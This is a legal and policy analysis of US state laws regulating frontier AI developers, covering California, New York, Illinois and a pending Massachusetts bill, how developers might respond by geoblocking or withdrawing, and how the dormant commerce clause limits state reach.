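# Can one US state's pre-deployment AI safety law bind frontier developers, or would they block the state?

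## What state laws require before a frontier model is released

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws regulating the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Massachusetts Senate has voted for a stricter bill that would require these companies to have outside experts test their models. Developers usually offer one model to the whole country, so one state's rule could change what people in every other state receive. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that, with Congress inactive, state legislators hoped their bills might become national standards in practice. A company could also respond by leaving the state. Which outcome is more likely depends first on what each law requires and when.

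The laws define most of their terms the same way. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that train such models and have, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

The base text of the Massachusetts Senate's proposal, *Senate No. 3178*, closely follows California's wording and defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight,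 or escaping the control of its developer or user. Information that anyone could find elsewhere in similar form does not count. The definition also excludes bias, defamation and lost jobs.

A pre-deployment safety law can bind developers by changing what they test, what they disclose, or when they release a model. It can have one of these effects without the others. For example, a company might publish far more than before and still release every model on its planned date.

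### Five strengths of mandate

A pre-deployment mandate is a legal duty that a developer must meet before it releases a model. State proposals fall into five levels of strength, although some duties in the middle levels follow a calendar schedule that isn't tied to a release.

Disclosure is the weakest requirement. The developer publishes how it manages catastrophic risk and what its tests found, but no official has to agree with the findings. The duty still has some force because the state can penalize false statements and readers can see when a test is missing.

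An audit adds an outside check on whether the company kept its promises. Because auditors judge the company against its own document, they can catch a broken promise but are much less able to fault a weak one.

In an independent evaluation, outsiders examine the model itself and judge how dangerous it is. They may publicly contradict the developer, but the developer can still release the model.

A ban on unsafe releases forbids a company from deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The company first decides on its own whether the risk is unreasonable. If the state disagrees, it has to persuade a court that the company was wrong, either by seeking an injunction before the release or by going to court afterward.

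An approval requirement reverses that burden. The company must wait for a state agency to approve the model before releasing it, just as a drug maker must wait for approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Only a ban or an approval requirement is a release gate, meaning a mandate that can stop a release.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Strongest mandate | Release gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
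| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Ban on unsafe releases | Yes |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Disclosure | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Replaced before it took effect | Ban on unsafe releases | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Disclosure | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, not yet in force | Audit | No |
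| Massachusetts Senate provisions | In a conference committee | Independent evaluation | No |

### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature passed the first serious attempt at such a law, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, to undergo an outside audit every year. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. Penalties for violations that led to serious harm could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for repeat violations.

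Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter law. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours where life is in imminent danger. The theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Legislators had already cut an audit requirement that would have started in 2030. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The law provides for court orders to protect whistleblowers, but not for court orders against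 a developer that releases a model without its report.

New York's bill was similar to California's but tougher. Stateline's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) described both bills as attempts to prevent AI from causing dozens of casualties or billion-dollar damage. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have sought an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

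Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and the rewrite became law in March 2026. It removed the ban on unsafe releases. The law now resembles SB 53, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Show Your Work*, an analysis from New York University's Stern School of Business, says an audit requirement was also dropped and blames months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

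Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315. Developers must submit their safety frameworks to independent auditors, who confirm that the companies comply with their own standards. Trade groups objected that certified auditors, auditing methods and accepted safety standards did not yet exist. NYU Stern calls that objection weak, but it has more force against a mandate to evaluate the model itself, because the evaluator has to judge the danger without a company document to measure against.

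The enacted laws are therefore near the bottom of the scale. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes them as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds an emerging consensus on the same core requirement, a published safety framework. Legislatures have twice passed a release gate, but Governor Newsom vetoed one and Governor Hochul negotiated the removal of the other.

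### The Massachusetts provisions

In October 2025 a Massachusetts legislative committee reported out the state Senate's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), which contained disclosure duties and a penalty cap of $1 million, much like SB 53. The provisions returned in July 2026 as part of a large economic development bill and still required only disclosure. The bill would have set up a commission to study whether outside audits were feasible, with a report due in March 2027.

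Senator Rush's amendment, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), deleted the commission and wrote audits and evaluations into the bill itself. The Senate adopted the substance of the amendment in the version it sent to the House, *Senate No. 3228* (2026). Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, called the result the most stringent set of state-level AI safeguards in the country.

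The process would begin with a risk report, which a large frontier developer would publish at least every 180 days. The report would assess the overall catastrophic risk from the developer's released models and from any model used inside the company whose capabilities materially exceed theirs. For each type of risk, the developer would describe how harm might occur, what it has done to prevent it and how much risk remains. It would have to provide enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion.

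Within 30 days of each risk report, and at least once every 120 days, the developer would engage an independent third party to assess every category of catastrophic risk. The evaluators would also examine how far the models can automate AI research and state whether they disagree with the developer's own report. A company that published a risk report every 180 days would need roughly four evaluations a year, because each report triggers one and the gap between those evaluations would always exceed 120 days, requiring another in between. If it published every 120 days instead, it would need three.

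Evaluators would receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents and the developer's "most capable frontier models". The text does not limit that phrase to models already on the market, so an evaluator could see a powerful model while the company was still using it only internally. This is the strongest reason to consider the provision a pre-deployment test. Handing a model over for evaluation does not count as deploying it. The developer may protect its secrets by requiring on-site review or restricting notes and copies.

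The evaluators would publish their report within 30 days of delivering it to the developer, with redactions only for trade secrets, security, public safety or legal compliance. The developer would have to link to the report. A separate annual audit would check the developer's compliance with its framework and its other disclosure duties.

Evaluators' independence is harder to secure. An evaluator must not depend financially on the developer, but the developer may pay it at market rates if no other funding exists and the result does not affect the payment. The attorney general would have to publish qualification standards for evaluators and explore licensing them, but the amendment allows a year for this, so the first evaluations could take place before the standards are set.

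None of these requirements ties the timing of an evaluation to a model's release. The only duty due at release is the transparency report, which a developer must publish "before, or concurrently with" deployment. A company can satisfy it with the system card (the technical document on a model's tests and limits) that many developers already publish. If a company completes an evaluation in March and releases a stronger model the following week, the next evaluation might not start until July, and the public might not read it until autumn. The chapter gives the attorney general no power to halt development, delay a release or take a model off the market, even if the evaluators conclude that the model is dangerous.

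Enforcement under the Massachusetts Senate text is also limited. Only the attorney general can sue, and penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They apply to a developer that fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The list does not include failing to commission an evaluation. Because the developer must link to the evaluator's report, the attorney general could argue that a company that never hired an evaluator broke the law by not providing the link, but a court might not agree. The text provides for injunctions only in the section that protects whistleblowers.

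Representative Cusack's proposal in the Massachusetts House, *Amendment #166 to H5562*, shows how legislators could close this gap. It would have required evaluations every 180 days, less often than the Senate's text, but it listed failure to conduct an evaluation as a violation and let the attorney general obtain an injunction to compel compliance. A court could then have ordered a company to let evaluators in. The court still could not have blocked a release, because the injunction could only enforce the chapter's duties, and the chapter imposes no duty to hold back an unsafe model.

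The start dates also need fixing. The amendment moves the chapter's start date from January 1, 2028 to July 1, 2027, but starts the audit and evaluation duties on January 1, 2027, six months before the chapter that contains them takes effect. A final version would presumably reconcile the two dates.

### Where the Massachusetts bill stands

The Massachusetts bill may never reach a final version. The House passed its economic development bill, which had no frontier AI provisions, by 148 votes to 2 on July 8, 2026 (Mendelsohn, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, 2026). The Senate replaced the House text with its own just after midnight on July 24. The Senate's $575.4 million borrowing package also included a disputed change to a tax rebate law (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). The House rejected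 the substitute, and both chambers named negotiators on July 30.

The bill is now in a conference committee, where three senators and three representatives write a single compromise text for both chambers to vote on. The deadline for such talks used to be July 31, but new rules let legislators hold formal sessions on conference bills after that date (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). The deadline is now the end of the session on January 5, 2027, when any unfinished bill dies. The committee was still negotiating on December 3. Representative Michlewitz, one of the House negotiators, said that lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then in conference, while Senator Rodrigues was optimistic.

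Senator Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, is one of the six negotiators and can argue for them. But they are easy to trade away, because the House never voted for them and the bill is mainly about housing, research funding and business grants. If they fail, the idea will probably return elsewhere. Washenko (2026) reported on December 7, in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, that a new California proposal, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors in the major developers and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

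### No state has a release gate in force

No state requires official approval before a frontier model is released. Of the laws covered here, only California's is already in effect, and it lets developers release any model if they publish the required documents on time. New York's act will do the same from January. The Illinois audits check whether a company meets its own standards, and the Massachusetts evaluations would inform the public but could not stop a release.

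The closest thing to a legal condition on release is one that a company sets for itself. SB 53 and the Massachusetts text both require a large developer to comply with its published framework, which must explain how the company weighs its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. If the framework says the company will not release a model above a certain level of danger without particular safeguards, releasing one without them is a violation. But the company decides how strict its commitments are, and it may loosen them later if it publishes the new framework with a justification. The Massachusetts draft requires publication "not less than 30 days after" the change, apparently a slip for "within 30 days".

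### What a company can do in response

A developer that faces one of these laws has five broad options. One is to follow the state's rule for all users everywhere. A developer can hardly avoid this when the law requires disclosure, because a report on a public website is available in every state, and an evaluation describes the same model wherever people use it.

A company can stagger the release, launching elsewhere first and in the regulating state once it has met the conditions there. It would gain little by doing this under the current laws, which let it publish the transparency report on launch day. It would have far more reason to do so if the state imposed a ban or an approval requirement.

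A developer can withdraw from the state by ending sales there or by geoblocking (refusing service to users who appear to be there). Whether withdrawing ends its legal duty depends on what connection to the state the law requires.

A frontier developer can challenge the law in court, lobby to weaken it as companies did in New York, or ask Congress to override it.

A developer could also break the law and pay the penalty. The Massachusetts maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation is 0.6 percent of yearly revenue for a company with $500 million, the smallest that the main duties cover. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in $3 million in under three hours. A developer that ignored the framework, two risk reports and four quarterly summaries of internal risk in a single year would owe up to $19 million if a court counted each missing document separately. That is still less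 than 4 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered. Anyone could notice the missing framework and risk reports, though, because the company would have to post them on its website.

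## Whom a state law reaches, and whether blocking its users ends the duty

A developer that stops serving a state escapes the state's law only if the law depends on serving people there. The connection that makes a law apply, called a nexus, can come from users and sales, but also from staff, servers or model training in the state. Even if a statute covers a company, the state's courts may lack power over it.

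### The territorial wording of the four texts

New York's RAISE Act has the clearest limit. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, as quoted in DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the enacted laws. Any one of these activities is enough, and "in part" suggests that even a small amount may be. An engineer in Manhattan who helps train a model may bring it under the act even if nobody in New York can use it. So may a data center near Buffalo that runs the model for customers in Texas. A sales office whose staff never work on the model probably would not.

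The clause describes the model but does not specify who must operate it. If a customer runs the model on its own machines in New York, the model is operating there, even if the developer has no staff, servers or direct sales in the state.

New York also bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a share of the program's costs. The developer must renew the statement every two years and list the address of each of its New York offices, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, another law firm's summary. The state publishes a list of the developers that have filed. A developer that fails to file when required can owe $1,000 a day on top of its unpaid share of the costs. This rule applies to the developer's own activity, so a developer that had really left New York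 could stop filing.

California's SB 53 has no comparable clause. Morrison Foerster notes that the law is not expressly limited to developers in California and may therefore apply outside the state. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The $500 million threshold counts a company's worldwide revenue. A developer could give up every customer in California and still meet both the definition and the threshold. Legislators had narrower wording available in an earlier California law on training data, which, according to the official summary printed with the bill, covers AI systems "made publicly available to Californians for use".

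Illinois combines the two approaches. DLA Piper finds no threshold of in-state activity for the act's general duties. But a developer may not build, release or run a frontier model even partly in Illinois unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. Filing does not require the state to judge the model safe. A developer that left Illinois completely could stop filing, but it might still be subject to the framework and, from January 2028, yearly audit requirements. The attorney general could argue that legislators deliberately left a territorial limit out of those duties, since they included one in the filing rule. The developer could reply that it makes little sense to audit a company that does not have to file.

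The Massachusetts Senate text contains no territorial limit. Its duties apply to any large frontier developer, and several have nothing to do with customers. Every three months, the company must send the attorney general a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, wherever that use takes place. It must also report critical safety incidents, which in this text include unauthorized access to model weights even if nobody is hurt. If thieves copied a model from a data center in Texas, the developer would have 15 days to inform Massachusetts, even if nobody in Massachusetts had ever used the model.

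Courts often presume that legislators did not mean to regulate conduct outside the state unless they made that clear. The California Supreme Court did so in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), as did the Illinois Supreme Court in *Avery v. State Farm* (2005). Massachusetts courts are harder to predict. In *Taylor v. Eastern Connection Operating* (2013), the state's highest court let couriers who worked in New York sue under Massachusetts employment law, the law specified in their contracts. A developer with no ties to Massachusetts would still have a good argument that the chapter does not apply to it, and the constitutional limits on regulating other states' commerce would strengthen that argument.

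| Text | Territorial limit | Developer blocks users but keeps model developers in the state | Developer has no users, staff or servers there |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None stated | Covered | Covered as written, but a court would probably read in a limit |
| New York RAISE Act | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Covered | Not covered, unless someone else runs the model there |
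| Illinois SB 315 | Only for the filing and fee | Covered, and must file | No filing; other duties open to dispute |
| Massachusetts Senate text | None stated | Covered | Covered as written, but hard to enforce |

Massachusetts legislators could remove the doubt by copying New York's clause. Alternatively, the attorney general could try to do so by regulation, since the chapter allows rules on its implementation and enforcement. A clear limit would make the law easier to defend, but it would also show developers how to avoid being covered.

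### When a state's courts have power over the company

Under the due process clause of the US Constitution, a company can be sued on almost any claim in its home states, normally where it is incorporated and where it has its headquarters. It can be sued in another state only if it deliberately built a connection with that state and the claim arises from or relates to that connection.

In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Supreme Court explained how close the relation has to be. People hurt in car accidents had sued Ford in their home states, although Ford had first sold the cars elsewhere. The Court allowed the suits because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same models in the states where the accidents happened. A developer that sells subscriptions to an AI model in Boston is in a similar position, and would struggle to keep a dispute about that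 model's safety documents out of a Massachusetts court.

A website that people in Massachusetts can only read is a much weaker connection. A developer that blocks users there removes the connection that best supports a lawsuit, and it can cite the block as evidence that it does not seek the state's business. But if the company sold subscriptions in Massachusetts while its framework was missing from its website, the attorney general could, even after the block, still sue over that period.

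An office is a deliberate connection too, but the claim still has to relate to it. If a developer's Boston staff test models for dangerous capabilities, a claim that the company failed to publish its risk assessments relates closely to their work. The link is much weaker if the office only sells advertising for another part of the business. Massachusetts's statute on out-of-state defendants also generally requires the claim to arise from something the company did in or to the state, such as doing business there.

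A developer that refused to serve Massachusetts customers would still have a duty to some of its staff there. The Massachusetts Senate text protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If a developer retaliated against one of them in Boston for reporting a danger, that employee could ask a Massachusetts court for an injunction, which would stay in force during an appeal.

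### Leaving the market and leaving the state

A company that threatens to "pull out" of a state usually means only that it would leave the state's market by ending sales and blocking users there. That is far easier than leaving the state itself, which would require moving its staff, offices and development elsewhere.

Blocking users in California would do almost nothing to free companies headquartered there from the state's law. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View and Meta in Menlo Park. If one of them blocked every user in California, it would still train models and decide on releases there, and California's courts would keep full power over it. The presumption against regulating conduct outside the state would not help the company, because it would be doing that work in California.

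Such a company could seriously argue that SB 53 no longer applied only if it moved both its headquarters and the people who build and test its models. Changing its official address would not be enough if the engineers stayed in San Francisco. Even after a full move, the company would probably want to keep selling to Californians, and those sales would give the state a new basis for applying the law.

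Massachusetts has much less leverage over these companies because none of them has its headquarters there. Its main ties to them are customers and, in some cases, branch offices such as Google's in Cambridge. Closing a branch or reassigning its staff costs a developer far less than moving its headquarters, so withdrawal is a more credible response to a Massachusetts law than to an identical California law.

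New York falls between the two. The largest developers are mainly based elsewhere, but the RAISE Act's words "developed ... in part" mean that even a modest engineering team in the state can bring a model under the law. To escape it, a company would have to give up its New York customers and make sure that nobody in the state worked on the model.

### How a company blocks one state

To refuse service to people in one state, a company has to work out which users are there. It usually starts with the IP address of each connection. Commercial databases match blocks of IP addresses to places, and the company rejects connections that appear to come from the state.

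Filtering users by location works better for countries than for states. An internet provider may use one block of addresses on both sides of a state border, and a mobile carrier may route a phone in Springfield, Massachusetts, through equipment in another state. An office worker's connection often appears to come from wherever the employer's network joins the internet. If a developer had a million users in Massachusetts and its filter missed 5 percent of them, 50,000 people would still get through. The filter would probably also block some people in New Hampshire and Rhode Island.

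Other information can fill some of the gaps:

- A billing address shows where a paying customer receives card statements. It tells the company nothing about people who use a free version.
- A phone number has an area code, but people keep their numbers when they move, so a Boston code may belong to someone who has lived in Denver for years.
- App stores let a developer choose the countries where an app is available, but not individual US states. The app itself has to check the user's location after installation.
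- A phone can report its position using satellite signals and nearby Wi-Fi networks, if the user permits it. Sports-betting apps rely on this method to keep bets inside the states that license them.
- Contract terms can forbid use in a state. They stop few people by themselves, but they help the company argue that it was not seeking customers there.

A developer that combined these checks could keep out most ordinary consumers, but it would still have to decide whom to exclude. A Boston resident visiting Florida has a Massachusetts billing address and a Florida network address, while a Florida tourist in Boston has the reverse. Under a clause like New York's, which concerns where the model operates, the tourist matters more than the traveling resident.

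People can also get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server elsewhere so that they appear to be there. VPNs are cheap, and interest in them has risen in states that require websites to check users' ages. A developer can reject the addresses of known VPN services, but many businesses use VPNs for ordinary security, so the developer would lose legitimate customers in other states.

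New York's scope clause sets no minimum number of users, so in theory a single New Yorker using a VPN could make a model operate "in part" in the state. A court would be unlikely to apply the law on that basis to a company that had made a serious effort to keep New Yorkers out. It would have less sympathy for a company that blocked free users but kept charging customers with New York addresses.

### Customers that a consumer block does not reach

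Much of a developer's business comes from outside its own website or app. Companies buy access for their employees, and software makers connect their products to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The legal definition of "deploy" covers all of this. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the RAISE Act amendments, applies the term to any release of a model to an outside party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". California and Massachusetts use nearly the same words, and none of the three definitions includes a location.

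#### Employers with staff in many states

When a developer sells access to a national company, the third party is the company. The company may have its headquarters in Ohio, sign the contract there and send all its requests through a data center in Virginia. The developer may not know that some of those requests came from employees in Boston.

The developer's argument that it deployed the model in Ohio would be weak under New York's wording if the customer had employees in New York, because the model would operate partly in the state whenever they used it. To withdraw completely, the developer would need a contract requiring the customer to prevent its New York staff from using the model, and would have to rely on the customer to enforce that rule.

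#### Models sold through cloud providers

Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models along with their own services. A developer that gives its model to a cloud provider for resale has already deployed it, since the provider is a third party. The provider then deals with the final customer, holds the billing records and sees the network traffic.

The duties remain with the company that trained the model. All three definitions require a frontier developer to have itself used, or intend to use, enough computing power to train a frontier model, so a cloud provider does not become responsible for someone else's model by reselling it. The provider therefore has no legal reason of its own to block customers in the state. A developer that wanted them blocked would have to negotiate that with the provider, which might be reluctant to tell paying customers that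 the service no longer works in one state.

#### Models inside other products

Someone in Massachusetts may use a frontier model through a bank's help page, a coding tool or a phone's writing assistant without seeing the model's name or dealing with its developer. Making the model available for such "combination with other software" counts as deployment. To keep the model out of the state, the developer would have to require every product maker to disable the model there, and those makers would have to impose the same condition on any business that resold their products.

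These laws would usually not cover the product makers, because a small company that adjusts a frontier model for customer service uses far fewer than 10^26 operations of its own. The developer would be asking hundreds of businesses to turn away customers so that it can avoid a duty that only it has.

#### Openly downloadable weights

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run the model. The word "copying" in the definition covers this directly. The developer can block downloads from addresses in one state and exclude that state in its license, but anyone elsewhere can copy the file to another website. After that, the developer cannot find out where the model is running or switch it off.

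A developer can hardly withdraw an open-weight model from New York, because under the state's wording the model is operating there as soon as somebody runs it there. Complying with a disclosure law is comparatively easy, since the developer publishes one transparency report when it releases the weights.

Continuing duties are harder to apply. The Massachusetts Senate text requires a large developer's regular risk reports to cover the models it "deploys externally". A developer that keeps a model's weights on its website is plainly still making them available. If it deletes them, it can argue that deployment has ended, even though thousands of copies may remain in use. The same uncertainty affects record-keeping, because the developer must keep each audit report until five years after deployment ends.

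### A developer that blocks only Massachusetts consumers

Suppose a large developer has its headquarters in San Francisco and 40 safety researchers in Boston. It also supplies a national insurer with 30,000 employees, 2,000 of them in Massachusetts. Suppose too that the Senate's provisions become law in their current form, and the developer responds only by blocking consumers whose network or billing address is in Massachusetts.

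The company would lose its consumer sales in Massachusetts but still have duties there. It remains a large frontier developer under the Massachusetts text, which doesn't depend on having customers in the state, and the state's courts can still reach it. The Boston researchers test the models that the risk reports are supposed to describe, and the insurer's employees in Massachusetts use those models every day. If the developer stopped publishing risk reports, the attorney general could bring a case closely related to both the testing and the insurer's use.

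Using New York's wording in the Massachusetts law would make little difference to this company. The researchers' tests are arguably part of developing the model, and the insurer's staff operate it in the state. The developer would have to deal with both before it could claim to be outside the law.

The developer could move the 40 researchers to California, at the risk of losing some of them. It would then have to ask the insurer to cut off access for its 2,000 employees in the state. The insurer might agree, but it might also prefer a supplier that could serve all its staff. The developer would then lose an account of 30,000 people to avoid a law in a state where one-fifteenth of them work. It would also need similar arrangements with its cloud providers and with every company that had built the model into a product.

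If the developer did all of this, the attorney general would have a weak case. The attorney general could argue only that the chapter has no territorial limit and that a few people still reached the model through VPNs. The developer could answer that Massachusetts courts had no power over it and that the legislature could not have meant to regulate a company with no business in the state. The developer would probably avoid the risk reports and the independent evaluations. California would still require it to publish its safety framework and a transparency report for each new model, and people in Massachusetts could read those documents even though they were blocked from using the model.

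## What the dormant commerce clause allows a state to demand

A developer that keeps serving a state can still argue in court that the state had no power to pass its law. The most obvious argument rests on the Constitution's commerce clause, which lets Congress regulate trade among the states. Courts have long held that this clause also implicitly limits what states can do. This limit is called the dormant commerce clause because it applies even where Congress has not acted.

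Challengers who invoke the dormant commerce clause argue that a state law discriminates against businesses from other states, that it regulates conduct wholly outside the state (the extraterritoriality objection), or that its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits (Pike balancing).

### Discrimination against outside companies

A law that favors local businesses over outside rivals almost always fails. Paul Mezzina, an appellate lawyer interviewed for a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, gave the example of New Jersey, which tried to reserve its landfills for in-state garbage. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

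None of the frontier AI laws openly favors local companies, and California's most heavily burdens companies based in California. A challenger would have a slightly stronger argument that the state is discriminating in Massachusetts, where no large frontier developer has its headquarters and the $500 million revenue threshold exempts local startups.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint in *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978). Maryland had barred oil producers from running gas stations. The state had no oil producers, so only outside companies had to give up their stations. The Court upheld the law because gas station chains from other states that did not produce oil could still compete there.

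Massachusetts could still create a problem through its rules for evaluators. If the attorney general accepted only firms with a Boston office, or required testing to take place in the state, the law would steer work to local businesses. The Court struck down an order of this kind in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the case that gave the balancing test its name. Arizona had told a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state before shipping them, which would have required a $200,000 packing plant that the grower did not need. Massachusetts can avoid the problem by writing standards that evaluators from any state can meet.

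### The pork case

The leading modern case is a challenge to California's Proposition 12, which about 63 percent of the state's voters approved in November 2018. The law bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs, or their offspring, if the breeding pigs were kept in spaces too small for them to lie down, stand up, stretch their legs or turn around. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost would fall first on farmers outside the state. Two farm groups sued, estimating that compliance would raise farms' production costs by 9.2 percent.

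The lower courts dismissed *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* without a trial, and the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal by five votes to four in 2023.

The producers had conceded that Proposition 12 treated Californian and outside farmers alike, so they asked for an "almost per se" rule against any state law with the practical effect of controlling commerce outside the state. Under that rule, courts would strike down such laws almost automatically.

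All nine justices rejected the proposed rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the main opinion, pointed out that many state laws, perhaps most, change what people do in other states. Income taxes lead some people to move, and environmental rules influence where companies build factories. The rule would have put all these laws in doubt.

The producers had relied on three older decisions, the most quoted of which is *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989). Connecticut had required out-of-state beer sellers to affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighboring states, so a brewer that wanted to offer a discount in one of those states had to consider what it had promised Connecticut. The Supreme Court struck the law down, partly because of its practical effect on sales outside the state.

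In *Ross* the justices read *Healy* much more narrowly. Connecticut's rule applied only to interstate sellers, and it discouraged customers from crossing the border to buy cheaper beer. On this reading, the rule was unlawful because it protected local business, and its effects in other states alone would not have made it so.

The Supreme Court upheld California's Proposition 12, which changed how farmers in Iowa housed their pigs, and Massachusetts has a pork law with nearly the same wording. A developer therefore cannot defeat a Massachusetts evaluation rule merely by showing that the rule would change how its engineers work in San Francisco.

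### Rules that apply directly to conduct in other states

In *Ross*, the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether a state may directly regulate transactions wholly outside its borders, because Proposition 12 regulates only sales in California. In a footnote, the Court distinguished *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), in which four justices had refused to enforce an Illinois securities law that directly regulated such transactions between people with no connection to Illinois.

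On the a16z panel, Mezzina explained the difference with a variation on the pork case, in which California made it illegal to raise pigs inhumanely anywhere if their meat later reached California. A farmer's offense would then occur in Iowa, when the pig was confined, rather than in Los Angeles, when the meat was sold. Mezzina thought such a law would still raise serious questions after *Ross*.

California's act, the general duties in the Illinois act and the Massachusetts Senate text have no territorial limit, so they resemble his altered example more than they resemble Proposition 12.

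The closest precedent for a state rule on how companies build AI models is *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), from the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Indiana had applied detailed rules for making e-cigarette liquid to factories in other states whose products were sold in Indiana. The rules covered the factories' sinks, cleaning products and contracts with outside security firms. The court held that Indiana could not regulate manufacturing elsewhere in this way. An out-of-state developer could argue that a state likewise cannot require it to contract with an outside evaluator.

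But *Legato Vapors* came six years before *Ross*. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Kwame Raoul* (2025), Chief Judge Virginia Kendall of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois questioned whether it is still good law, finding that the appeals court had relied on the broad reading of *Healy* that the Supreme Court later rejected. Proposition 12 also makes the right to sell in one state depend on how producers work in another, which is much of what Indiana's law did. *Legato Vapors* is therefore weak authority against a law about in-state sales, but it is more useful against a duty that applies even when a developer sells nothing in the state.

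#### Drug prices as the test of what survives

Courts are now working out the remaining limit in drug-pricing cases. Minnesota penalized generic drug makers for excessive price increases on drugs that reached Minnesota consumers. Manufacturers usually sell to national wholesalers and do not control where the drugs go next. The state conceded that a Colorado manufacturer could face a penalty for the price it charged a New Jersey distributor.

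In *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025), a three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit kept Minnesota's drug price law on hold. The panel held that a state still may not control the price of a sale wholly outside its borders, and that a challenger need not prove discrimination. The court refused to rehear the case that August (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause*, 2025). In November the trial court entered final judgment after the parties reached an agreement.

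Three months after the Eighth Circuit's ruling, Judge Kendall refused to block a similar Illinois law and called *Ellison* a misreading of *Ross*. In her view, the dormant commerce clause now contains only two tests, discrimination and Pike balancing. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia had taken a similar position in 2024, when it held that a law's reach beyond the state does not by itself invalidate it without protectionist intent or effect.

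The drug makers have appealed the Illinois ruling to the Seventh Circuit. In an appendix it filed with the court, the Association for Accessible Medicines (2026) relies on *Legato Vapors* and argues that *Ross* left intact the ban on directly regulating out-of-state commerce. The parties were still filing briefs in July 2026, according to the docket in Georgetown Law's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul*.

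A challenge to Connecticut's cap on generic drug prices has reached the Second Circuit. The court declined to block the cap during the appeal (Keller, 2026, *Conn. Drug Price Cap Survives Distributor Challenge, For Now*) and heard arguments in May 2026.

These appeals matter for AI because a Seventh Circuit ruling would bind the federal trial courts that would hear a challenge to Illinois's AI law, and a Second Circuit ruling would do the same for New York's RAISE Act. Neither would bind courts in Massachusetts, which is in the First Circuit.

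Even a complete victory for the drug makers might not help an AI developer much, because *Ellison* is about prices and an evaluation rule does not set any. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's memo for an industry group, calls the strength of a claim like the drug makers' uncertain when the state is not regulating prices.

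#### Other limits on a state's reach

A developer could make the same objection under other parts of the Constitution. William Jay, another lawyer on the a16z panel, imagined an Idaho law that fined people for traveling from Virginia to England and drinking a pint there. Idaho has no connection with the trip, so the fine would violate the traveler's right to due process.

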